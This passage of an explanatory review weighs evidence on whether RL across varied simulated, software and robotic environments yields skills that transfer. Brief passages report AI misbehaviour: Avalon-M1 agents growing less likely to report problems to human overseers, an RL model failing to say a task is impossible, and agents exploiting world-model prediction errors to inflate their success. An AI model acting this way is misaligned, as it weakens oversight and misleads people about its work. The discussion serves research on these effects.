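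The researchers also recruited 100 people, who practised on 23 tasks and then attempted 30 hand-written ones. With repeated tries, AdA's scores rose about as steeply as theirs, or more steeply. This compares only how fast each learned within a task, since AdA already had the equivalent of more than 400 years of experience in XLand. The people also complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

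The human players succeeded on a few tasks that AdA failed. One of these, Spacer Tool, requires the player to use one object to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. The people had presumably learned to do this with sticks and brooms before they saw the simulator. They were the only players in the experiment who brought skills from outside the simulator, and this kind of transfer matters most for the second premise.

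The most direct evidence that variety itself helps comes from a comparison of two pools of tasks. The smaller held 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 landscapes and 50,000 games, and the larger held 25 billion, from 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games. Networks of the same size did better on new tasks after training on the larger pool, and a bigger network gained more from it than a smaller one, as would be expected if big networks had been partly memorising the smaller pool. But the number of landscapes and the number of games both rose about tenfold, so the comparison can't show whether new rules matter more than new landscapes. Testing Zhang and colleagues' 2026 argument that only variety in the rules prepares an agent for changed rules would require an experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed.

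Variety was not enough by itself, either. A network with an older kind of memory, which compresses everything it has seen into a fixed-size summary, did not learn to adapt on these tasks. A large network did worse than one about a tenth its size when trained from scratch, and did better only when it began by imitating a small trained agent. Training also limited how long agents kept adapting. Agents that had trained with at most six tries stopped improving after about 13. When Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened the memory, the agents kept adapting through episodes of more than half an hour.

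### Kinetix

An agent in XLand always has the same body, but Matthews and colleagues at the University of Oxford vary the body as well. Their simulator, Kinetix, builds two-dimensional scenes from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, so one task may involve a two-legged walker and another a pinball table. The agent sees the whole scene and controls every motor and thruster in it. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red.

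The generator produced tens of millions of scenes. For each scene size, an agent trained for five billion steps and then, with no further training, attempted the scenes of that size from a set of 74 that the researchers had designed by hand. The agents solved most of the small scenes and some of the medium ones, but improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. Matthews and colleagues suspect that more complex random scenes are more often impossible to solve, which leaves the agent less to learn from.

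They also tested whether the agent had learned to move unfamiliar bodies, by placing a target overhead and measuring how closely the body lined up beneath it. The agent steered a car very well and a snake-like chain somewhat less well. It did better than chance with 2,000 randomly assembled bodies, but worse than with the hand-designed ones.

General training helped more when further training followed it. On the large scenes, an agent with general training usually learned much faster than one starting from scratch. It learned to complete a hopping task and a walking task that it had failed at first and that agents starting from scratch never mastered reliably. But on a scene with a thruster and large obstacles, it learned more slowly than an agent starting from scratch.

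Practice on other tasks can make a hard one learnable, as in a scene called Car-Ramp. A car has to jump a gap to reach its target, and it must first back away to gather enough speed. Kinetix adds a small reward for getting closer to the target, so the agent loses points at first when it backs away. Agents that trained only on this scene never reached the target in a billion steps. The agent with general training succeeded about 5% of the time without ever having seen the scene, and a little further training made it reliable. Practice on other scenes had supplied the first successes, as pretraining does for a language model. Matthews and colleagues stress that this was the exception, happening on only 2 of the 74 scenes.

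### How far the transfer goes

In all three experiments, the researchers tested their agents in the simulator used for training, so much of each world stayed the same.

| Experiment | What varied in training | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| XLand | landscapes, goals, other players | body, controls, physics |
| AdA | landscapes, goals, rules about what objects turn into | body, controls, the form that rules take |
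| Kinetix | bodies, motors, obstacles | goal, two-dimensional physics, full view of the scene |

Within those limits, the evidence for transfer is good. Two separate teams, using different learning methods, found that trained agents could handle new tasks from the same generator and then learned harder ones faster than agents starting from scratch. The hand-designed tasks extend this evidence a little, but they are closer to the training tasks than their names suggest. The Kinetix generator could in principle have produced all 74 of the hand-designed scenes. The XLand agents had never played hide and seek, but they had played games in which the goal was to see another player.

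These results don't establish that an XLand agent would learn an Atari game or a household chore any faster than an untrained agent. One practical obstacle to testing this is that the agent receives its goal in a fixed code and can only move around and handle objects, so someone would have to replace parts of its network before it could attempt anything else. Language models are easier to test because they can attempt very different tasks through text.

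Supporters of the premise can reply that the generators were too narrow. Matthews and colleagues make a similar complaint about most RL environments, and they consider even XLand limited because all its tasks involve the same kind of agent moving about. The failures fit this reply fairly well. The XLand agent fell into a pit because it had never encountered one, and AdA could not use a tool in a way its world rarely required. AdA's better results with the larger pool also fit. But supporters could say the same after any failure, however wide the generator, so the reply means little until they say in advance what a wider generator should achieve.

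A test could use sixteen game generators with different physics, goals and kinds of challenge, all with the same screen and keyboard interface. The researchers would set four aside and train separate agents on one, two, four, eight and twelve of the others, giving each agent the same number of steps. They would measure how well each agent did in games from the four unseen generators, and how much further training it needed there. As a control, another agent would get many more tasks from a single generator.

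If results in the unseen worlds rose steadily with the number of generators, and extra tasks from one generator did not have the same effect, narrowness would have been the problem. If results stayed flat, or rose only in worlds that closely resembled the training ones, the reply would have failed. The size of the gain would also matter. Going from 12 generators to 12,000 takes about ten doublings, so if each doubling brought only a small improvement, the second premise could be true but too expensive for anyone to act on.

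## Software environments and how far trained skills transfer

Because language models work through text, researchers can train a model in one environment and test it in a very different one, which was impractical with the XLand agent. Most of these environments are software, because a computer can run thousands of copies at once and reset each to the same starting state.

### What models practise on

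Mathematics and programming tasks are still the most plentiful, according to Barber and Denain. But one founder of a company that builds environments told them that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Early programming tasks resembled the bug repair described above. Newer ones add more of the tools a working engineer uses, such as a code editor, GitHub for sharing code and Linear for tracking jobs.

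Copies of websites and office programs are a growing part of the market. An agent might look up five-year growth rates in a copy of Bloomberg's financial terminal, or file an expense report. It sees a screenshot or a structured text version of the page and responds by clicking and typing. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many of these copies are buggy and useless. A model that trains on a buggy copy may also learn to work around faults that the real product doesn't have.

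Tool interfaces let a model use software without a screen. The model gets a list of functions, each with a name, description and expected inputs, and calls one by writing a short structured message. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. These environments don't need pages designed for them, so programs can generate them in bulk. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a collection of 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. Each environment consists of code and a database, which the model accesses through a set of tools.

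### From prompt to weight update

Suppose a model is asked to make a pivot table (a summary table) showing revenue by region in a copy of Excel. The prompt contains the request and a description of the available tools. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, such as one to open the sales file. The environment runs the call and adds the result to the text. The model reads the result and writes another call, repeating this until it declares the job finished or runs out of turns. A grading program then opens the saved file, compares the table with a reference solution, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

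After several rollouts of the task, the training program weights the tokens the model wrote by each rollout's relative score, as in the bug-repair example. It skips the contents of the sales file and the error messages because the model did not choose them. The updated model then attempts the next batch of tasks.

This procedure rewards whatever the successful rollouts had in common, including habits that work only in this copy of Excel. If revenue is in column D of every training file, a model that goes straight to column D scores as well as one that reads the headings first, and it finishes sooner. Only the second model succeeds on a file with a different layout, so the grader will score it higher only if the training files vary in layout.

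### Why the tasks need a spread of difficulty

A task that the model never passes produces no update. The people Barber and Denain interviewed also worried that such a task may be impossible, for example because a file is missing or the reference answer is wrong, rather than just too hard for the model. One founder would accept a task with a pass rate of zero only if a person had solved it without seeing the answer.

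A collection in which every task had a 3% pass rate, near the lowest practical level, would also work badly, because with eight rollouts per task, 78% of the groups would contain no success. The mixture of easier and harder tasks described earlier avoids this if the tasks share skills. One interviewee would drop a task once the model passed it about 70% of the time. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight still contain both a success and a failure, so the interviewee would presumably drop it because harder tasks are a better use of compute.

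Skills carry over from easy tasks to hard ones when the environment stays the same. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) divided the tasks in five environments into easy and hard sets. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only the easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, its score on the hard tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5 out of 100. Training on easy tasks before hard ones beat training on a random mixture in seven of ten comparisons, but never by more than three points, so having both kinds of task seems to matter more than their order.

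### Mechanize's "GPT-3 moment"

In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect that RL training across thousands of varied environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Before GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, developers usually pretrained a model and then tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and it often did better than models tuned for them. Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the earlier stage, with models that learn a few specialised environments and do badly outside them. Their company, Mechanize, sells RL environments, so it stands to gain if laboratories agree.

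Barnett and colleagues estimate how much practice larger-scale RL would need by scaling up from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person roughly six years of continuous work at five minutes each. Its RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A run a thousand times larger would use 6 × 10²⁶, which they consider comparable to what leading developers use for pretraining. If developers repeated each task as often as DeepSeek did, that run would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, which Barnett and colleagues round to 10,000. By the estimates they cite, Windows Server 2008 and the video game GTA V each took about that much human work.

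People could hardly write that many tasks by hand. Pretraining avoided the problem by using text that already existed, and Barnett and colleagues propose using existing software the same way. In "replication training", a model receives a detailed specification of a program and must write a copy that behaves identically. A simple first target would be a command-line tool that encrypts files. The grader runs the original and the copy on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Larger programs would give the model practice at following long instructions exactly, noticing its own mistakes and continuing through work that would take a person months.

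Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that thorough tests are hard to write and that people seldom need an exact copy of an existing program. They doubt that replication training would lead to full automation of work, because a model could become an excellent programmer and still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

Another difficulty with the comparison to GPT-3 is that GPT-3 learned from text about cooking, law and family quarrels as well as code, whereas every replication task involves writing a program from a specification. By the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, thousands of these tasks in the same terminal would mostly be new tasks under one set of rules. Training on them could produce a very good programmer without testing whether RL generalises beyond programming. The essay reports no experiment on that question, but others have since run several.

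### New tasks compared with new environments

Xi and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model in each of their five environments and tested every copy in all five. Besides WebShop, they used SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items using Minecraft recipes), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and BabyAI (moving around a simple grid). The table gives the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B.

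| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it had trained, but only 3.4 in the others. A model with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with average gains of 51 and 3.3 points. Most of what these models learned was therefore specific to one environment, though 15 of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments rose.

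The largest gain outside the training environment was on WebShop, where training on SearchQA raised the model's score from 28.6 to 47.1. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to search for the key details instead of pasting the whole shopping request into the shop's search box, as it tended to do before training. Training on WebShop raised its SearchQA score by only two points, so two environments can share a skill that one of them teaches much better than the other.

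Training in one environment can also make a model worse in others. After training in BabyAI, the larger model's WebShop score dropped to 10.3. Xi and colleagues conclude that the model had come to rely on the list of valid actions that BabyAI shows at every step, which WebShop doesn't provide. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.2 to 4.5. Reliance on the list may explain particular failures, but it doesn't predict which environments they will occur in.

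These results are evidence that practice in a single environment does not produce general skill. Barnett and colleagues would expect this, since their prediction is about practice in thousands of environments.

### Does it help to add more environments?

*Agent World Model* compares training in 10, 100 and 526 environments. Training in 10 made the agent much worse on outside benchmarks, probably because it overfit to them. With 100 it improved a good deal, and with 526 it improved further. *Agent-World* (2026) went up to 1,978 environments, and the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the gain came by about 500 environments, and further additions helped less. The score on one of the four tests, on web search, rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the average gain.

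Developers who add environments usually add training data too, which could explain part of such gains. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) includes a comparison without this problem. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, and another trained on 20,000 artificial ones from four environments, with tasks such as predicting a program's output or working out a program from examples. Despite having less data, the second copy did better on mathematics tests that neither had trained for.

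In August 2026, *SPADE* (2026) described a "growing consensus" that the next gains for agents would come from more environments rather than better algorithms. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), from the same month, presents evidence that adding environments does not always help. In its tests of agents that work with images as well as text, the success rate in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Each environment had 256 training samples, so the drop was not due to less practice in each one. Training on a selected subset with less than a fifth of the data produced better results than training on the full set.

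The same agents also got worse in familiar kinds of environment, falling from 66.3% with 40 training environments to 42.1% with 160. This suggests that they had trouble learning so many things at once, as well as transferring what they learned. A larger network or a better mixture of training environments might fix this. But for a developer with a fixed model and budget, buying another hundred environments could be a mistake.

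For tool use, the type of training environment may matter less than expected. *EnvScaler* (2026) compared training in environments that closely resembled the test environments with training in those that resembled them least, and found almost the same improvement. The models were probably learning habits that any set of tools requires, such as reading a function's description and asking for missing information. Even the least similar environments had the model call functions and read their results, so this is evidence of transfer between sets of tools, not from tool use to unrelated tasks.

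Laboratories' own reports mostly find that trained skills transfer, but they are less useful for explaining why. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one of the cleaner tests. DeepSeek took a version of its model that had not yet been through RL and trained it only on synthetic agent tasks. The model improved substantially on three outside tool-use benchmarks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) makes the broader claim that RL on programming tasks, taken from real GitHub issues and scored by unit tests, also improved mathematics and general reasoning. Xiaomi also trained on terminal work, web development and general tool use, so the mathematics result is better evidence of transfer than the improvement on other agent tasks.

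In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning describe training a model with 120 billion parameters in 147 environments, including some in which agents build software from scratch, which is close to what Mechanize proposed. The average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. But the model worked as a team of up to nine copies that divided the labour and exchanged messages, so part of the gain may come from better teamwork. In two of three safety scenarios, the agents also became less likely to report a problem to human overseers, though they still refused to take part in it. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because no reward in training depended on reporting.

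The largest reported number of training environments is for M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) lists it as having trained in more than 200,000. Some developers count every task as an environment, so the figure could mean 200,000 tasks under very similar rules. It therefore does not mean that M2.5's environments were a hundred times as varied as those in *Agent-World*.

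### When the tools or the observations change

An agent can fail on a familiar task because the software between it and the task, called a harness, has changed. The harness includes the instructions at the start of the prompt, the tools and their names, the format of the results, the rule for what to keep when the conversation grows too long, and the order of work. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) made three versions of each of these five parts, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. One version of the tools, for example, replaces their names with meaningless codes and adds useless tools to the list.

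They then trained one copy of a model in a single harness and another in 18, chosen so that, for any two parts of the harness, every combination of their versions occurred equally often. Both copies had the same tasks and the same amount of training. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model completed on ClawGym-Bench, a test of general office and file work. The last column is for Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents, which neither copy had trained with.

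| Training | Original harness | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| no RL | not given | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| RL in one harness | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| RL in 18 harnesses | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The copy trained in one harness lost nearly 12 points when the harness changed. The copy trained in 18 harnesses lost only one point, and it did as well as the first copy in the original harness. Training in varied harnesses seems to have removed most of the loss, but the test harnesses were new only as combinations, because every version of every part had appeared somewhere in the second copy's training.

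In Claude Code, the harder test, the advantage of the varied training shrank to 3.6 points, and the score stayed ten points below the one in the original harness. The model without RL did slightly better in Claude Code than in the 18 new combinations, so Claude Code itself does not seem to be the obstacle. The benefit was clearer on a second benchmark, PinchBench, where RL in 18 harnesses raised the model's score in Claude Code to 60%, while RL in one harness left it at about 50%, no better than before training.

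Bai and colleagues also trained a smaller model on all 243 harnesses, and it did worse than when trained on the selected 18, even though the full set included the test harnesses. Both runs used 4,800 groups of rollouts, so each harness got about 20 groups instead of about 270. On ClawGym-Bench, going from one harness to three added 11 points, while going from three to 18 added only four more.

Bai and colleagues treat the harness as separate from the environment, but under Zhang and colleagues' definition, changing the available tools or what the agent observes creates a new environment. If that is the right way to count environments, some useful variety takes little work to create, because a program can rename tools and reformat results in an existing environment. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company with its own AI laboratory, similarly adds faults to its training environments and gradually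 increases them. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that this made the model considerably more robust.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates recorded solutions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model by each method on simple map queries and calculations until it was close to perfect, and then changed one thing at a time. They replaced tool names with random codes, returned results as plain text instead of structured data, and made a tool fail without warning. Both models got worse. The supervised model kept relying on the names and sequences it had memorised. The RL model was better at working out what a tool did from its description, but it was bad at recognising that a task could not be done. Its reward had depended on giving a correct answer in the right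 format, so training had given it no reason to report that there was no answer.

### When the rules change

A developer can also change how an environment behaves without building a new one. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) wraps extra code around an existing environment and leaves its grader unchanged. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the code can hide the mug in a drawer at the start, block the cleaning action until the agent is holding the mug, or add a second task after the first. A language model studies the agent's failures, writes changes that target the agent's weaknesses, and keeps those that leave the task difficult but possible.

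Most of their results concern stored skills, which are short pieces of advice that the system writes from past rollouts and puts in the agent's prompt. The model's parameters do not change. With advice from the altered environments, agents completed 70.4% of household tasks of unfamiliar kinds in ALFWorld, compared with 61.4% with advice from the original environments. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the rates were 52.6% and 49.9%. That gap is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so it may be due to chance.

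Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with RL on an 8-billion-parameter model. Training in the altered version of ALFWorld rather than the original raised success on familiar kinds of task from 81.4% to 87.9%, but made no real difference on unfamiliar kinds (88.8% against 89.6%). This was the only test in which they measured transfer after updating the model's weights.

The controlled tests suggest that a skill survives a change of tool names or formats fairly well if the model has met similar changes in training. When the actions, feedback and required knowledge all change at once, as they do between WebShop and ALFWorld, a small model keeps only a few points of its gain and sometimes does worse than before training. The tested models had 3 to 30 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Larger models may transfer skills better, as AdA's larger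 networks did in simulated games, but Xi and colleagues found almost the same average gain in unfamiliar environments with 3 billion parameters as with 7 billion.

Developers can get around weak transfer by training in each environment that matters. Xi and colleagues found that this works well. A model that had learned WebShop and then trained in TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 of a model trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed. Training in five environments one after another gave results close to those from training in all five together, though scores on ALFWorld and SearchQA fell somewhat along the way. A company that wants an agent for twenty known programs could build copies of all twenty for training and not worry much about generalisation. This isn't possible in an open-ended domain, because nobody can list the environments in advance.

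## Robots and learned simulators

Supporters of training robots point out that things in the physical world spill, jam and break in ways that no task designer planned, while games and office software contain only the variety that somebody has put into them. Physical feedback is also hard to dispute, because a badly fixed shelf will fall even if a model has written a convincing explanation of why it will hold.

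Motor skill is also an example of what text leaves out. You can learn from a manual to fold the sleeves inward, but not how hard to pinch the cloth. *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an agent that plays video games, links this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess has been easier to automate than clearing a dinner table. The researchers also tested two versions of Gemini, Google's language model, that had not trained on gameplay. Despite considerable work on their prompts, these models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks across ten virtual worlds. This supports the first premise, and games probably understate the problem, because pressing one key makes a character walk or swing an axe.

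Acting in the physical world has observable results, but they don't come with a score. When a robot drops a cup, its camera records the fall, but a person or a program must still decide whether the attempt failed.

### Does acting improve abstract reasoning?

Some people hope that controlling real objects might teach a system to reason better about problems in words, as well as motor skills. Children learn about balance, containment and cause by handling things, and adults use the same ideas in abstract arguments.

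The scores in *SIMA 2* are slight evidence of the opposite. DeepMind trained a small version of Gemini on a mix of ordinary pretraining data and recordings of people playing games, which it learned to imitate. DeepMind then trained the model by RL on game tasks where a program could check for success. The table shows the change in the model's score on three tests that don't involve games, as a percentage of the original model's score.

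| Test | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

A model that began with 60 points in mathematics would end with about 51. The researchers call these losses modest, which may be fair for an agent that has learned to press keys. The mathematics score partly recovered during RL, but the other two scores fell further, so the results don't consistently show that acting in games helped.

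This was a test for forgetting, and it had no control model that received the same amount of extra training on something else. A better experiment would mix recorded or simulated action into pretraining from the start, hold total computation fixed, and compare the model's reasoning scores with those of a model trained without the action data. For now, the idea that physical practice improves abstract reasoning is a conjecture.

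Transfer from language to action is easier to demonstrate. SIMA 2's training in games used only English instructions, but the agent also followed instructions in French and Mandarin. When told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it inferred that this meant the red one. The knowledge of other languages and of the colour of tomatoes came from pretraining, and the training in games let the agent use it.

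### The cost in robot-hours

Suppose a company uses the group method described earlier to teach a robot a ten-minute task. A group of 64 attempts takes 10.7 robot-hours, and resetting the objects adds another 2.1 hours if each reset takes two minutes. That provides the data for one update on one task. If the robot succeeds only 1% of the time, it will need about 100 attempts, or 17 hours excluding resets, to produce both a success and a failure to compare.

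With 100 tasks in each batch, an update would take 1,067 robot-hours. A fleet of 100 robots could finish that in 10.7 hours, but 100 such updates would occupy the whole fleet day and night for more than six weeks. Given enough computers, a simulator can run all 6,400 attempts at once. It can also reset them instantly, and simulated robots don't need repairs after a fall.

QT-Opt, an early large robot RL project, learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). Even at ten seconds per grasp, that would be about 1,600 robot-hours for one skill.

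### Jang's argument against relying on RL

In *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), the robotics researcher Eric Jang argues that RL gets harder as the tasks become more varied. He compares two ways to train a robot for millions of different situations. In supervised learning, someone supplies a good action for each situation, and the network can learn from tens of thousands of examples at once. In RL, nobody supplies the action, so the robot has to find out how well it is doing and which of its actions made the difference.

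Both take many trials to measure. If a robot succeeds at a task half the time, estimating its success rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 trials for that task alone. Jang estimates that RL needs roughly H(s₀) × H(a) times as many rollouts as supervised learning to get an equally reliable update, where H(s₀) and H(a) are the entropies (a measure of variety) of the starting situations and of the actions the robot might take. If both entropies double, this multiplier quadruples. He calls the estimate "hand-wavy", but notes that OpenAI's Dota 2 team needed millions of examples in every batch.

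However, a learner can improve without an accurate estimate of its success rate on each task. GRPO's groups of eight rollouts are far too small to provide one, but many of the errors cancel across tasks, so the update still tends to help. Jang argues convincingly that RL is inefficient on varied tasks, but less convincingly that it cannot learn them.

RL from stored recordings would not require new attempts, but Jang thinks errors can compound in many such methods. They train a network to predict future reward using targets that come partly from the network's own predictions. His colleagues tried two of these methods on large robotics problems and found plain imitation easier to get working.

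Jang proposes to rely mostly on supervised learning. A network would learn to imitate every recording, good or bad, given a label that describes how it turned out. From recordings of a robot pouring water, some labelled "clean" and some "spilled", it would learn to produce either result, and users would then ask for "clean". The spills would also help teach the network how a jug moves. He cites AlphaStar's developers, who found that imitating players of all levels, with each player's level as an input, worked better than imitating only experts.

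Asking a robot for a clean pour may not work if every pour in its training data was a spill. Jang hopes that large networks will often extrapolate beyond their examples. When they do not, the robot has to try something new, which requires more hours of robot time.

### π\*0.6, a robot that practises

The robotics company Physical Intelligence has combined labels like Jang's with practice on real robots. Its model, π\*0.6, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how it learns a task:

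1. The model, which has already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, imitates people doing the new task.
2. The robot attempts the task. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
3. A second network learns from these attempts to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. A program labels an action "positive" if it improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold, and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive.
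5. The model trains on all the recordings by supervised learning, with the label as part of its input. In use, the label is always "positive".

The robot loses one point for each step. If the second network predicts 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900 more, the advantage is 1,000 − 900 − 50 = +50, because the robot progressed faster than predicted. If it predicts 980 instead, the advantage is −30. This gives the robot feedback throughout a long task, even though a person judges the attempt only once, at the end. It assigns credit more finely than GRPO does.

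After the robot learned from its own attempts at folding varied laundry and making espresso, it completed more than twice as many tasks per hour and failed roughly half as often. A stricter test required it to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. Physical Intelligence also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours straight.

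For assembling cardboard boxes, each round consisted of 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with human help. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original rate after the second. If every attempt lasted the full ten minutes allowed, each round would take 160 robot-hours, and two would take 320. A company with a few robots could manage that. The method limits robot time by making very few rounds of updates and reusing all the earlier recordings in each one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that working in rounds lets developers check the robot between updates.

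People still have to judge the attempts, correct some of them and reset the scene. The robot also explores very little, finding new approaches only through random variation in its own behaviour or when an operator shows it one. This works when the robot is already fairly good at the task, and RL on language models depends on the same condition.

The important limitation for the second premise is that Amin and colleagues specialise the model for each task and measure improvement on that task. We cannot tell from their results whether practising with boxes makes a robot any better at laundry.

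### How Jang's argument has fared

π\*0.6 is good evidence for Jang's recipe. On the T-shirt task, Amin and colleagues gave the same recordings to PPO, the older RL method that GRPO simplifies, and to a form of imitation that puts more weight on better actions. Both produced much slower robots than the labels did. But PPO normally learns from fresh attempts by the current model, and here it had to use stored ones, so the comparison does not show it at its best.

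The robot still needed a reward and its own attempts, so supervised learning did not remove the need for the data RL uses. Jang allows for this, since he wants improvement from experience but treats that goal as separate from the particular algorithms people use to achieve it.

Jang was partly right about language models. Developers do rely on supervised pretraining for most of a model's general knowledge, as he recommended, but they then use the kind of RL he hoped to avoid, and it works. Tests with more software environments are also inconclusive. As environments were added, some agents got worse, as Jang would expect, while others kept improving. XLand's agents learned from a huge variety of games by RL, but only with enormous amounts of practice. This evidence suggests that RL can learn from varied experience, but often inefficiently.

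### Simulated robots and randomised physics

Developers can save robot-hours by training a controller in a hand-coded physics simulator, such as those behind XLand and Kinetix, and then installing it on a robot. But the controller may come to depend on the simulator's exact settings. If a simulated mug always has the same friction, the controller can learn a single push that moves it ten centimetres. On a real table that is wet, the same push might send the mug over the edge.

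Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings for every attempt, such as friction, weight, motor delay and perhaps lighting. No single push works in every simulation, so a controller with a memory does better if it nudges the mug, observes how far it slides, and adjusts. Jang describes this as the controller working out which world it is in. Training in many different rooms favoured experimenting for the same reason in the earlier example with pairs of objects. If the real world falls within the range of the simulated ones, the controller can treat it as another variation.

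But the program can vary only what the simulator represents. The flattened boxes in Physical Intelligence's tests stick together and bend. If a simulator treats cardboard as rigid plates that never stick, varying friction and weight will not prepare a robot for two sheets that come up at once. Someone would first have to notice the problem and add the missing physics.

Widening the ranges requires more training, because the controller has to learn to handle many worlds that don't exist. It may learn slow, cautious movements that work in all of them. A developer also can't tell from simulated results alone whether the ranges are wide enough, since every simulated test leaves out the same things.

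Similarly, Zhang and colleagues suggest generating many controlled variants of the one environment where a software agent will eventually work. They consider the objection that agents may learn the quirks of artificial environments and fail elsewhere, and reply that controlled variation is still valuable for developing and testing learning methods because real-world data rarely provides it. This is a fair reason to use simulators for research, but it does not reduce the gap between simulation and reality.

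### Training inside a world model

A world model might capture sticking cardboard without anyone writing the physics, if it was trained on enough video of cardboard. World models are also central to Yann LeCun's case that language models are not enough. The main example of an agent trained inside a world model is Dreamer 4, a DeepMind system that learned to play Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a world made of blocks. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of human play without letting it interact with the game.

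The world model first learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues then added an agent that imitated the players, and a reward predictor that learned to recognise the completion of 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, the agent trained by RL in games generated by the world model, each starting from a real clip from the recordings. The agent chose an action, the world model predicted the next frame, and the agent chose its next action based on that prediction. The reward predictor scored the result, and the training program used the score to update the agent.

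Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the actual game, in 1,000 one-hour episodes. The agent made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7% of episodes. Finding one takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. A comparison agent, which started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and only imitated the players, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time.

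Part of that advantage existed before RL. An agent that started from the world model and only imitated the players did better than the one that started from Gemma 3, which suggests that predicting video teaches something useful for acting. Imagined practice improved the results further, especially on the hardest items, and made the agent faster.

An earlier version had found diamonds by playing the actual game. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), this took up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days at Minecraft's normal 20 steps per second. That is acceptable in a game, but a half-trained robot could do a lot of damage in that time. Hafner and colleagues took on the harder problem of training from recordings because it avoids this danger.

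World models could also learn from the huge supply of video without recorded actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the mouse and keyboard actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, predictions kept 85% of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of image accuracy, and all of it by another. The model could also apply actions it had learned in Minecraft's ordinary landscapes to two very different regions, where it had seen video but no actions. But a model that had seen no video of one such region predicted it poorly, so a world model's breadth depends on what its videos cover.

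### How prediction errors mislead the agent

A small mistake in ordinary video generation just looks odd, but in RL, training can reinforce behaviour that works only because of the mistake. *Physical AI* warns that agents may exploit such errors, inflating estimates of their success.

Hafner and colleagues give an example from a test with human players. A player tried to build a wall in Oasis, a world model of Minecraft that competes with Dreamer 4's. After the player had placed a few blocks, the model generated large structures that the player had not built. An agent trained there could learn to place a few blocks and wait for the rest of the wall to appear, which would fail in the real game. Players completed 5 of 16 tasks in the larger version of Oasis and 14 of 16 in Dreamer 4's world model.

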